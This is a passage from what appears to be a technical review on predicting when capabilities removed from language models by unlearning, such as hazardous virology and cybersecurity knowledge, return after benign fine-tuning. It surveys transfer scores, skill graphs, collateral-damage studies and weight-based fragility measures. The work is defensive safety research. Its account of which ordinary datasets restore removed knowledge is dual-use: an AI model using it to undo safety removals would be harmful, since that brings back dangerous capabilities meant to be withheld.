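where x is an image, y a label and w_i the weight. This quantity is the weight's Fisher information. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the predictions. Averaging it over groups of weights gives every task a list of numbers of the same length.

To compare tasks a and b, they rescaled the two lists and took one minus the cosine between them:

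d(a, b) = 1 − cos( F_a / (F_a + F_b), F_b / (F_a + F_b) )

For example, the lists (4, 1) and (1, 4) become (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the distance is 0.53 in either direction. For a directed score, Achille and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the source's distance from a trivial task:

d(a → b) = d(a, b) − 0.15 × d(a, trivial)

This favours complex sources, since a network trained on a demanding task usually has more to offer.

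Both scores were used to choose a specialised network for each of 50 species-identification tasks. The best possible choices gave an average error of 31.2%. Choosing by the directed score raised that error by 10% in relative terms. Choosing by the symmetric distance raised it by 43%, which was worse than the 30% increase from using the same general-purpose network for every task.

The method takes little compute because it needs one calculation per task instead of a training run per pair. But squaring the gradients discards their signs, and the first-order rule for regrowth depends on those signs. If one dataset pushed the weights towards the removed knowledge and another pushed them equally hard in the opposite direction, their lists of squared gradients would be the same.

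### How well task descriptions work for language

Vu and colleagues adapted the Fisher method to BERT and compared it with two simpler ways of ranking 32 possible source datasets for a target. One ranked the sources by number of training examples, and the other by how closely BERT's average internal signals on their text matched those on the target's text. The table shows the average position of the best source in each ranking when the target had 1,000 examples. A perfect ranking would put the best source at 1, and a random ranking would put it at 16.5 on average.

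| Target tasks | Dataset size | Text signals | Fisher | Text and Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Word labelling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The Fisher method worked well for question answering and word labelling, but for classification it was only slightly better than counting examples. When the sources were also limited to 1,000 examples, the best source for a classification target ranked 11.6th on average. Neither the Fisher method nor the text signals captured the benefit that DROP gained from word labelling. This failure is worrying for a regrowth forecast, because a developer most needs warning about datasets that nobody would suspect.

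*Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the Fisher calculation with the squared gradients that an optimizer already accumulates during training, which takes less compute and makes the method easier to use. This version ranked sources slightly better than the original. Both beat ranking by dataset size, but that is a weak baseline, as the table shows.

### Scoring a frozen model

Other methods test how useful a model already is for a target task, without training it. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) starts with a classifier and a labelled target dataset. Suppose the classifier can label images only as cat or dog, and the target dataset has two photographs of lynxes and two of wolves. The classifier gives each lynx a 90% probability of being a cat and each wolf a 90% probability of being a dog.

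LEEP first works out how the old labels correspond to the new ones. Here, "cat" goes with "lynx" 90% of the time. It then uses this correspondence to predict the new labels. The probability it gives to "lynx" for a lynx photograph is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The score is the average logarithm of the probability of the right label:

LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log( Σ_z P(y_i | z) θ_z(x_i) )

where θ_z(x_i) is the probability that the classifier gives to old label z for example x_i, and y_i is the right new label. The result here is log 0.82, or −0.20. A classifier that gave 50% to everything would score −0.69.

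Calculating LEEP takes only one pass through the data. Across 200 target tasks made from the CIFAR100 image dataset, the correlation between LEEP and accuracy after fine-tuning was at least 0.94 for each of two source networks. But these tasks had from 2 to 100 classes, and more classes tend to lower both LEEP and accuracy. When every task had five classes and 50 examples per class, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.76.

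Nguyen and colleagues also used LEEP to choose among nine source networks. It worked well when they retrained only the last layer, but when they fine-tuned the whole network, neither LEEP nor the measures they compared it with predicted accuracy well. Comparing how readily altered models will regain a removed capability is closer to this harder case.

LEEP needs a source model with a fixed set of categories, which language-model pretraining does not provide. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, avoid this by using the model's internal signals, or features. Their score measures how well a linear rule can predict the target labels from the features:

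LogME = max over α, β of (1/n) log ∫ p(w | α) p(y | F, w, β) dw

F is the table of features, y the labels and w the weights of the linear rule. α and β control the expected size of those weights and the noise in the labels. Averaging over all possible values of w, instead of picking the best one, makes a high score from a lucky fit less likely.

In a language example, LogME took 1,157 seconds, almost all of it spent extracting the features, while fine-tuning with a search for good settings took 100,200 seconds. Kaichao You and colleagues tested the score on up to eight language models for each of seven tasks, and it ranked the models in exactly the right order on three. They acknowledge that the score describes the features only as they are before fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation for a removed capability, because fine-tuning may be what repairs the features.

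### Choosing examples by their gradients

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) presents the method closest to what forecasting regrowth requires. Given a few examples of a desired skill, the method searches a large instruction dataset for the examples most likely to improve that skill. It assumes no particular relationship between the skill and the data, so researchers could use the same calculation to look for harmless examples likely to restore a removed capability.

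The method adds up the first-order rule over several points in training. Xia and colleagues first train an adapter on a random 5% of the collection for four passes, saving the model after each. At each saved point, they compare the gradient of the skill examples with the step that the Adam optimizer would take on a candidate:

score(z) = Σ_i η_i cos( ∇L_skill(θ_i), Γ(z, θ_i) )

Here θ_i is the model after pass i, η_i is the average learning rate during that pass, and Γ(z, θ_i) is Adam's step on candidate z, leaving out the learning rate. Compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers saves memory. Calculating gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but the results can be reused for any number of skills.

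The LESS paper compares models trained on the 5% of examples that LESS scored highest with models trained on a random 5%, and describes the advantage as 2 to 5 points. When the same model was used for scoring and training, the advantage ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 points on three tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Given one Bengali question as a guide, simpler methods picked Bengali texts for unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example of the same kind of question answering.

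The method needed the practice run to work well. Llama-2-7B averaged 46.0 with random selection, 46.2 with selection based on gradients from the original model before any practice run, and 49.3 with the full method. A forecaster who measures gradients only on the altered model, without a practice run, could therefore learn very little. The comparison is imperfect because Xia and colleagues had to use a simpler formula without Adam for the original model.

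Gradients from one model also helped to choose data for others. Xia and colleagues expect this to work when the gradients of different examples are related in roughly the same way in both models. Unlearning may change those relations, so the original model could be a poor substitute for the unlearned one.

LESS has been shown to pick useful examples, but not to predict how far a score will rise. It doesn't account for interactions between examples, so two identical examples count twice as much as one. Xia and colleagues also warn that a lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Ye and colleagues used a similar calculation to search for datasets with hidden side effects, but they too were looking for extreme cases.

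### Equivalent hazardous data

Transfer can also be expressed as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models of many sizes on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They then worked out how much more Python a new model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. When Python was scarce, the answer followed a simple law:

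D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the amount of extra Python, in characters, that would have helped as much as pretraining did. D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is roughly the number of weights. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. When half the pretraining data was code in other languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed the same.

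For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the law with its constants for text predicts that pretraining is equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues give a ratio of about 1,000 for this case in their illustration of the measured results, so the law can be wrong by a factor of two even within the range they studied.

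A similar measure for an altered model would be its equivalent hazardous data, H:

S_retain(H) = S_altered(D)

The left side is the score of a retain-only model after training on H tokens of hazardous text, and the right side is the altered model's score after harmless training on D tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an altered model reaches 78% after training on ordinary instructions, and that a retain-only model needs 50 million tokens of virology to reach the same score. The harmless instructions would then have restored as much as a retain-only model could learn from 50 million tokens of virology. If the removal had erased everything, H would stay close to the amount of hazardous text that would raise a retain-only model's score as much as the harmless data does.

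H would indicate the danger better than a rise in test score, because it measures how much learning the stored knowledge saves. But the published law can't predict H for regrowth, which always happens without target data. With no Python at all, D_F is zero and so is D_T, which would mean that pretraining transfers nothing. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this by treating the model as if it had seen one character. The formula in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) accounts for the amount of pretraining separately, but it also needs some fine-tuning examples from the target.

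We also have no reason to expect H to follow a smooth curve. If harmless training makes stored knowledge accessible again, H could jump from almost nothing to tens of millions of tokens within a few hundred steps. Measuring H for real virology would mean training models on hazardous text, so it would be much safer to start with TOFU's invented authors.

### Forecasting what a model will forget

Forgetting is the opposite of regrowth, in that new training makes a model worse at something the training data doesn't contain. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict which old examples a model would get wrong after they corrected a single mistake. In one strange case, correcting a model's mistake on a question about research methods in public relations made it misjudge whether two questions about losing weight meant the same thing.

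They used older language models with 400 million to 3 billion weights and checked examples from 36 earlier tasks. Each correction made the model forget between 1% and 10% of the examples it had previously got right. Their simplest forecast ignored the new training and flagged any example that earlier corrections had often disturbed. Their best method also learned a list of numbers h for each example, and predicted

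P(forget j after learning i) = σ( h_i · h_j + b_j )

where σ turns any number into a probability and b_j reflects how often example j had been forgotten before.

They graded the forecasts with the F1 score, which is 100 only if a forecast catches every forgotten example without a false alarm. When they trained all the weights of BART0, the simple forecast scored 55.8 and the best method 67.2. For the larger FLAN-T5, the scores were 48.4 and 51.5. On tasks that the forecasting method had not been trained on, the simple forecast scored 46.2 and the best method 50.1. Without b_j, the best method's score fell to 34.9, so most of what it could predict about new tasks came from information about which examples were fragile.

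Jin and Ren also tried a formula derived from the first-order rule, using only the model's last layer. It scored about 69 when they trained just that layer. When they trained every weight, its score dropped to 43.3 on BART0 and 12.7 on FLAN-T5, well below the simple forecast.

Even a mediocre forecast helped reduce forgetting. Correcting a series of errors in BART0 lowered its accuracy on old examples by 9.3%. Retraining on random old examples during the corrections reduced the loss to 5.8%, and retraining on the examples that the best forecasting method had flagged reduced it to 1.6%. A developer could likewise use a forecast of regrowth to decide which parts of a removal to reinforce during later training.

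The two researchers later studied tables of forgetting, with a row for each new task and a column for each old example. They found that these tables often have low rank, meaning a few patterns account for most of the entries. In the simplest case, each entry is the product of two numbers, one for how disruptive the task is and one for how fragile the example is. A forecaster can then estimate a missing entry from the others.

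### Filling in a missing entry

The same idea could save a developer from training every altered model on every dataset. The figures in this table are invented and show regrowth in points for three altered models, with one result missing.

| Later training | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Recipes | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| General biology | 30 | 16 | ? |

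If each entry is a dataset's strength multiplied by a model's fragility, the ratio between two models is the same for every dataset. With maths problems, model C regained 30/20 = 1.5 times as much as model A. General biology restored 30 points in model A, so the estimate for model C is 1.5 × 30 = 45. The same calculation from model B gives 3 × 16 = 48. Using the recipes instead of the maths problems gives 48.75 from model A and 52 from model B. The average of the four estimates is about 48.

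The forecast could not come true if the removal had lowered model C's score by only 40 points and the capability could not rise above its original level. A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by predicting the change in loss, which can vary over a wider range, and then converting it to a score.

A worse error would occur if model C had a trigger that responded only to biology. Results from maths problems and recipes would not reveal that trigger, and neither would results from models that lacked it. The missing entry could then be far from 48, and the developer could not tell this from the table.

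Hawkins and colleagues' multilingual tests suggest that a single pattern may not be enough. English data raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful requests by 35.3 points and Hindi data raised it by 46.6, a ratio of 1.32. English data raised Llama-3.2-1B's compliance by 3.9 points, so the same ratio would give a rise of 5.1 points with Hindi data, but the actual rise was 16.0. These results concern refusals in very small models, but they show that the method can fail badly when a dataset's effect depends on the model.

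### From transfer to regrowth

Researchers built all these scores for normal models learning new skills. An altered model may have damaged features but still store the capability, and these two conditions can mislead a forecaster in opposite directions.

Damaged features can make a model appear to have little to transfer. LogME works much like a linear probe, and linear probes found almost none of the removed knowledge in Li and colleagues' RMU models. A low LogME score would suggest that the capability would be hard to restore, yet ordinary training has often reversed RMU.

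Measuring transfer in the original model doesn't reliably predict which training will bring back a removed capability. Instruction training undid most of the removal in the altered Qwen3.5, but the original had little left to gain from it, so a transfer matrix measured on the original would have made that training look harmless. A retain-only model would have room to improve, but its results wouldn't reflect whatever the removal had left in the altered model's weights.

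LESS is the most promising of these methods because it can use the altered model's own gradients during a short practice run. That run might begin to restore the capability, and the developer would then see this directly and might not need the LESS score. The score would be most useful for ranking many datasets after one practice run on a mixture of them.

To show that a measure of transfer can also predict regrowth, an experiment would have to calculate the measure beforehand and test it on new combinations of altered models and datasets. The measure would also have to beat a forecast that uses only each model's average fragility and each dataset's average effect, since Jin and Ren found a similar average hard to beat. No published study appears to have done this with Task2Vec, LEEP, LogME or LESS. The nearest evidence is the gradient comparison in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, but it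 covered only two datasets about invented authors, and the researchers used it to explain a result they already had.

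## How dependencies between capabilities affect regrowth

A transfer matrix shows how much training on one task helps another, but not why. One possible reason is that one capability depends on the other. Capability B depends on capability A if gaining or losing A changes how easily a model gains or performs B. For example, long division depends on subtraction, so a model that got worse at subtraction would also make more mistakes in long division. A developer who knew which capabilities hazardous biology depended on could check whether a dataset would strengthen any of them.

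Test scores alone can't show that one capability depends on another. Large models tend to beat small ones at both French and chemistry, so the two scores rise together, but teaching a model French would not teach it chemistry. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained much of the variation in scores across many language models. A forecaster can learn from this which scores go together, but not what would happen to comprehension if unlearning damaged reasoning. That requires an experiment that changes one capability and holds everything else constant.

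### Skill graphs from training experiments

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) test whether skill B depends on skill A. They train one copy of a model on B alone and another on an equal mixture of A and B, for the same number of steps. If the mixture gives a lower loss on B, they draw an arrow from A to B. This is a strict test, because the copy trained on the mixture sees only half as many examples of B. The arrows between all the skills form a skill graph.

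LEGO, an artificial task, requires a model to follow a chain of statements, each of which sets one letter equal or opposite to another. A model with 125 million weights learned to find the third value in the chain in 35.9% fewer steps when it was also trained to find the first and second. In three-digit addition, training on the tens digit helped a model learn the ones digit in 32% fewer steps, although nobody needs the tens digit to work out the ones. The dependencies between a model's capabilities therefore don't have to match human logic, and an expert's list of what virology requires could miss some of them.

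The graph depends heavily on how researchers divide data into skills. Chen and colleagues found 97.4% of the possible arrows when they treated the instruction types in Alpaca as skills, 42.7% for task categories in a large instruction dataset, and only 3.9% for sources in a collection of legal texts. A forecaster would flag almost every dataset using the Alpaca graph and almost none using the legal graph. Grouping examples by text similarity didn't help much. It sorted at most 39% of the LEGO examples into the right skill, compared with 61% for grouping them by how their losses fell during training.

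With 23 skills, testing each skill alone and every pair takes 276 training runs, 23 for single skills and 253 for pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a shortcut. They trained the model briefly on each skill alone and recorded whether its loss on the others fell. This resembles a regrowth test because the model never trains on the target skill. They used the shortcut to choose training data for 12 task categories that they left out of training, and their choice gave a lower loss than random or uniform sampling on 11 of them.

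To plan a longer course of training, they assumed that

L_B(t+1) = L_B(t) × (1 − Σ_i A_iB p_i)

where L_B(t) is the loss on skill B after round t, p_i the share of the data devoted to skill i, and A_iB the strength of the arrow from i to B. If half the data has an arrow of strength 0.10 and half an arrow of 0.02, the loss falls by 6% each round and by 46% over ten rounds. The formula treats each arrow's strength as fixed and adds the effects together. It would fail for a suppressed capability that stayed blocked through several rounds and then returned suddenly. Like a transfer matrix, a graph measured on an intact model could also lack the arrows that matter after a removal.

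A language model can guess the dependencies with much less work. *CurLL* (2025) built a graph of school skills this way, rating each prerequisite from 1 to 5. One guess made an English skill from a later developmental stage a prerequisite for a science skill from an earlier stage. A guess based on how children learn would also be unlikely to connect maths problems with virology.

### A hierarchy inferred from finished models

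Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues tried to infer dependencies between capabilities without training a model for each one (*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2025). They used the scores of more than 1,500 models on six public benchmarks. Many of these models were fine-tuned from the same few base models, and comparing those that share a base model removes differences due to pretraining.

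They assumed that, among the versions of one original, each capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities it depends on plus an independent contribution:

z_i = Σ_j w_ji z_j + ε_i

z_i is the level of capability i, w_ji is how strongly it depends on capability j, and ε_i is what fine-tuning added directly to capability i. The strengths w_ji may differ between original models, but the relation between capabilities and benchmark scores must be the same for all of them. The method first splits each family's scores into independent contributions, then searches for one set of capabilities, in one order, that fits every family.

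For four base models from the Llama and Qwen series, a chain running from general reasoning to instruction following to advanced mathematics fitted the scores well. Jikai Jin and colleagues tested the link between instruction following and mathematics by fine-tuning three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and the models' scores on hard maths problems rose. They suggest that some of the maths gains seen after fine-tuning come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. Similarly, one of Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models regained much of its score just by answering more questions.

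The link from reasoning to instruction-following is less certain. When the researchers added two smaller original models, the capability at the top of the order became a trade-off between the two. The assumption of independent contributions is also doubtful, since people who fine-tune models often add instructions and maths problems together, and this habit could look like a dependency in the results. The three capabilities are also too broad for a developer to use them to predict which of two ordinary datasets would restore virology.

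### Repair of shared components

A dependency can lead to regrowth if removing a hazardous capability damages something general that it shares with ordinary capabilities. Ordinary training then repairs the shared part, which brings the hazardous capability back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gives a simple example involving invented authors. Unlearning suppressed a stock phrase, and training on questions about other people restored both the phrase and the forgotten names.

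Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, blame most failures of unlearning on damage to concepts that other knowledge depends on. A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by forgetting either the fact or what "capital" means. By their measure, which compares the weight changes for two sentences, unlearning the fact about Paris disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself.

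A layer's weight change is the product of two lists of numbers, the signals entering the layer and the gradients coming back to it. A change calculated from one text affects another in proportion to the overlap between their incoming signals. Suppose the signals are (3, 1, 0) for a question about France's capital and (3, 0, 1) for one about Spain's, where the first number represents "a question about a capital". The overlap of France with itself is 3×3 + 1×1 = 10, and its overlap with Spain is 3×3 = 9, so the effect on Spain is 90% as large as the effect on France. If the developer sets the shared first number to zero before calculating the change, the effect on France falls to 1 and the effect on Spain to 0, so each step is weaker but affects only France.

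CIR subtracts the directions in the signals that vary most across the unlearning texts, on the assumption that directions this common are general. In their main setting, Sondej and Yang remove the average and 24 further directions from the incoming signals, and 36 from the gradients.

Deeb and Roger's test retrains a model on some of the facts removed from it and checks whether the others come back. In 50 runs that removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, this retraining undid only the part of the removal that came after the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. The 0.1% limit was found by trial and error, however, so the pattern needs confirming on new runs.

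In biology, CIR reportedly reduced accuracy after retraining 80 times as much as the better of two older methods. This ratio is large mainly because the older methods achieved almost nothing. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the better one lowered it by about one point at most. The absolute scores are more informative. Without any training on a retain set, CIR left the model at 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity after retraining. In tuning runs on cybersecurity, circuit breaking alone ended at 57.2%, circuit breaking with CIR at 43.7%, and CIR with a new unlearning loss at 37.4%. Some of the remaining accuracy may be guesswork, since the right answer was the longest option in about half of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy.

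Retraining on the removed facts is probably a harder test than training on most customers' data, but nobody has reported training a CIR model on ordinary instructions or maths problems. The results also don't prove that repairing the damage brings the knowledge back. A method that changes only what is specific to a fact may cause less damage and also erase the fact more thoroughly. In that case, imprecise removal would explain both the damage and the regrowth, without the damage causing the regrowth.

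### Damage to neighbouring subjects

If shared components matter, removal should do the most harm to subjects close to the removed one. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured this with 100 forget sets, each made of 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL on two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. When gradient ascent was applied to Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its old level on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on different topics. Accuracy on questions about the passages, tested only for this combination, fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. The order of the perplexity increases was the same for every model and method, although NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage.

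Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. They defined it as

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on other text) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

so a value of 0 means no spillover and 1 means equal damage. The averages above give about 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for different ones. They then trained simple statistical models on 80 features of the texts, such as length and variety of vocabulary. The most useful feature was the distance between the average positions of the two sets in a numerical map of meaning. On a topic left out of training, the best predictor for each model and method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation. How well the predictions rank the risks is less clear, because Su and colleagues give a rank correlation of 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama in one place and at least 0.86 in another.

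Some loss in neighbouring subjects is legitimate, since a model that had never read the forget set might know less about them too. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) measure the loss beyond this by comparing an unlearned image classifier with one retrained without the deleted images. After they made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the number 9, the digits that the network represented most similarly to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to the retrained version. For a simple linear model, they proved that the excess error on a retained example grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted one, so an overlap of 0.8 would produce 16 times as much excess error as an overlap of 0.2.

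Jin and colleagues found the same concentration in large language models when they tested REX, their method based on removable modules. Ten biology and health subjects contain 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in MMLU scores after REX removed hazardous biology. Four computer-science subjects contain 3% of the questions but accounted for 27–46% of the drop after REX removed cybersecurity. The table gives scores before removal, after removal and after instruction training.

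| Removed subject and model | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 86.9 → 66.9 → 72.8 | 81.7 → 79.0 → 79.7 | 83.2 → 32.4 → 42.8 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 88.7 → 68.2 → 76.8 | 84.4 → 83.2 → 83.5 | 83.4 → 29.6 → 55.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 81.5 → 59.8 → 66.5 | 73.1 → 70.3 → 71.2 | 78.9 → 33.6 → 41.3 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 81.8 → 58.5 → 65.3 | 82.5 → 81.4 → 81.8 | 57.6 → 28.2 → 27.3 |
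| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 87.4 → 72.1 → 77.4 | 85.0 → 84.4 → 84.2 | 58.9 → 26.3 → 29.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 69.7 → 47.3 → 59.2 | 74.5 → 72.7 → 73.8 | 50.8 → 29.4 → 34.0 |

The instruction data contained no life-science material, yet ordinary biology recovered by 6 to 9 points, which fits the idea that general training repairs shared components. In both domains, the model whose neighbouring subjects recovered the largest share of their loss also regained the largest share of its hazardous knowledge. But each domain has only three models, and recovery in neighbouring subjects is evidently not always enough to restore hazardous knowledge. In Qwen3.5, computer science recovered by nearly 7 points while hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell by 1. The removable modules were in place during this training, so the pattern may differ for other methods.

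### Does the damage predict which tasks restore the capability?

The first-order rule gives a reason to think so. One step of gradient ascent on the removed material moves the weights by +η g_F, which changes the loss on an ordinary task by

ΔL_T ≈ η g_T · g_F

By the same rule, a later training step on that task, at the same learning rate, changes the loss on the removed material by the same amount in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, training on the tasks that removal damages most therefore does the most to undo the removal. If this held in practice, a developer could test the altered model on a range of ordinary tasks and treat training data for the ones that got worse as risky.

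This is still a hypothesis. None of the experiments on collateral damage trained the altered models on different tasks to see which tasks restored the removed material. The symmetry also weakens in realistic cases, because the gradients differ between the original and altered models, and training on a retain set hides some of the damage. RMU doesn't use this kind of step.

Some of Jin and colleagues' results are also evidence against using ordinary benchmarks to find the damage. PDU removed biology from Intern-S2 while lowering its MMLU score by only 1.2 points and leaving its maths score unchanged, yet instruction training almost completely reversed the removal. After a second version of RMU, the same model still scored 85.8% on biology and health subjects, less than 3 points below the original, but its hazardous biology score then rose from 33.3% to 81.0%. On Gemma 4, RMU cut the score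 on those subjects from 81.5% to 60.4%, and more of the removal lasted. So across models, heavier damage doesn't seem to mean more regrowth.

Sondej and Yang could reply that a 0.1% rise in loss is far too small for a multiple-choice test to detect. Their explanation could then still hold, but a forecaster would have to measure the loss on each candidate dataset before and after the removal. A fair way to test the explanation would be to take these measurements for perhaps twenty datasets, train a fresh copy of the altered model on each for the same number of steps, and check whether the datasets with the largest rises in loss restored the most capability. The test should also check whether the rise in loss predicts regrowth better than similarity of subject to the forget set does, since loss rises most on data close to that set.

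### Rebuilding from component skills

A capability could also return even if its removal left no remnant for later training to repair. Barez and colleagues warn of this case when they say that a model may reconstruct hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge. Suppose a developer has erased a city's location from a model, but later training data gives the city's distance from several other cities. If the model knows where those cities are, it could work out the missing location.

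Chen and colleagues' results suggest how training on component skills might help a capability return. A model learning to write questions in Spanish reached a 4.1% lower loss on that skill when three-quarters of its training examples were replaced with examples of writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages. The model still needed some examples of the target skill, so this shows that related training can make a skill easier to learn, not that it can restore the skill by itself.

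The most direct evidence comes from *When Forgotten Facts Return*, which studies a much simpler system, a network of facts. Its retain-only model also recovered some of the forgotten facts, so the study counts only the recovery beyond that model's. Suppose an altered model regained 30 points and a retain-only model gained 12 from the same data. Then 18 points would come from what the removal had left behind, and the other 12 would come from learning or rebuilding, which even a perfect removal could not prevent.

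O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models learned no hazardous biology from Wikipedia, which suggests that rebuilding is slow or rare for that subject. But those models were small, and a stronger model may infer more from the same text. If so, the risk from rebuilding would grow as models improve, even with perfect removal methods.

### Facts, procedures and multi-step skills

When an arbitrary fact such as a birthday returns after benign training, the removal must have left it in the weights, which suggests repair. A procedure such as finding a bug in a program can return through repair or relearning, because it follows general rules that a model can learn from other examples.

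A multi-step skill can improve even when the removed step doesn't return. Suppose a task has five steps that succeed independently, and removal has cut one step's chance of success to 20% while the others stay at 80%. The model completes the whole task 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 8% of the time. If ordinary training raises the other four steps to 95%, the success rate doubles to 16%, but a question about only the removed step would show no regrowth.

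Most experiments cover only facts, partly because facts give the clearest evidence. If a model is trained on some problems that require a skill and then solves new ones, it may have learned the skill from that training rather than recovered it. Deeb and Roger filtered skill-based questions out of WMDP for their tests, and Sondej and Yang then kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters. That left 487 questions, of which Llama-3.1-8B answered 347 well enough for them to be used. Factual answers are also easier to score than a long piece of work, and publishing a realistic test of a dangerous procedure would itself be dangerous.

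Methods that work on facts may do worse on skills. CIR treats signals common across texts as irrelevant, which is reasonable for a rare fact about a virus. Sondej and Yang warn that this assumption fails for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose signals are often common. Skills such as planning an experiment or debugging code probably have the same problem. A developer could study this problem safely by removing a harmless procedure, such as solving LEGO chains, and then training the model on the individual steps.

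## Predicting regrowth from the altered model's weights and activations

Jin and colleagues' six large biology removals kept between 2% and 36% of their effect after the same instruction training, so some altered models are much more fragile than others. If a developer could measure fragility directly, it could reject a fragile version before anyone trained it further, even without knowing what data customers would use.

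### Distance from the original weights

The simplest measure is how far the removal moved the weights:

d = √( Σ_i (θ_alt,i − θ_orig,i)² )

where θ_orig,i is weight i in the original model and θ_alt,i the same weight after the removal. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this idea on small image classifiers, for which a retain-only model takes little compute. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and made it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes. They chose the least typical aeroplanes, because a network can recognise a typical one without ever having seen it.

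The retain-only network correctly classified slightly less than half of the 500, and several unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy to about that level. The researchers then trained the altered networks on the retain set alone. In networks altered with methods such as SCRUB and circuit breaking, accuracy on the unlearned aeroplanes rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The retain-only network's accuracy stayed the same after this training, so the altered networks must have kept some information about the 500 pictures in their weights.

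Siddiqui and colleagues compared twelve removal methods and found that methods that moved the weights farther generally resisted recovery better. They designed two of the methods to move the weights far. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network on retained images, and the other rewards distance during training. These two moved the weights farthest and were among the most resistant, which is better evidence that distance matters than a correlation among existing methods would be. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, so some of the resistance may have come from damage to the network.

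They also measured whether accuracy drops along the straight line between the original and altered weights, by testing mixtures of the two in varying proportions. If accuracy stays high throughout, no barrier separates the two networks, and later training might easily return the altered one to the original. SCRUB's networks had no barrier, while the retain-only network did. However, a method they designed to build a barrier produced a large one without moving the weights far, and it resisted regrowth less well than the two distance methods. This measure may be useless for language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports a barrier of zero for 42 altered versions of a small Llama model, so the measure cannot rank them.

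### Which weights the removal changed

A model's weights can change a lot without the model losing the targeted knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* describes adding random noise to many of the weights of Qwen2.5-14B. This moved the model 404 units from the original, compared with 26 for RMU, but its cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. A forecaster who relied on distance would call the noisy model very robust, even though it had lost almost none of the capability.

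The researchers' alternative is the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which depends on which weights the removal changed. To calculate it, they run the original model on 128 passages from the forget set and 128 from the retain set, and record how strongly each input to each layer is active. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, they then define

F_ij = |W_ij| × x_j(forget) / x_j(retain)

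R_ij = |W_ij| × x_j(retain) / x_j(forget)

where x_j is the strength of input j on each kind of text. A large F_ij marks a weight that matters more for the forget set, and a large R_ij one that matters more for the retain set. With D_ij as the square of the change that the removal made to the weight, the score is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

For example, suppose a layer has two weights, both equal to 1. The first weight's input has strength 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second weight's input has strengths 1 and 4. F is then (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). If the removal changes only the first weight, by 1, D is (1, 0) and FRAG is 0.998 − 0.062 = 0.94. If it changes both weights by 1, the two cosines are equal and FRAG is zero. The second removal moves the weights farther, 1.41 against 1, but its lower FRAG means it is ranked as more fragile.

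The reason for expecting this to work comes from how a layer learns. Its output is y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, so the gradient for one weight is

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) × x_j

If the input x_j is zero throughout the later data, the gradient for its weight is also zero, so training leaves that weight at the value the removal gave it. A removal confined to such weights would survive any training on data that never activates their inputs.

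Real inputs are rarely completely inactive, and nearly every weight matters at least a little for both kinds of text. Training can also change earlier layers so that an inactive input becomes active, or restore the capability through other weights. The gradient argument is therefore only a first-order approximation, like the rule for predicting a dataset's effect from its gradient.

### How well FRAG predicts recovery

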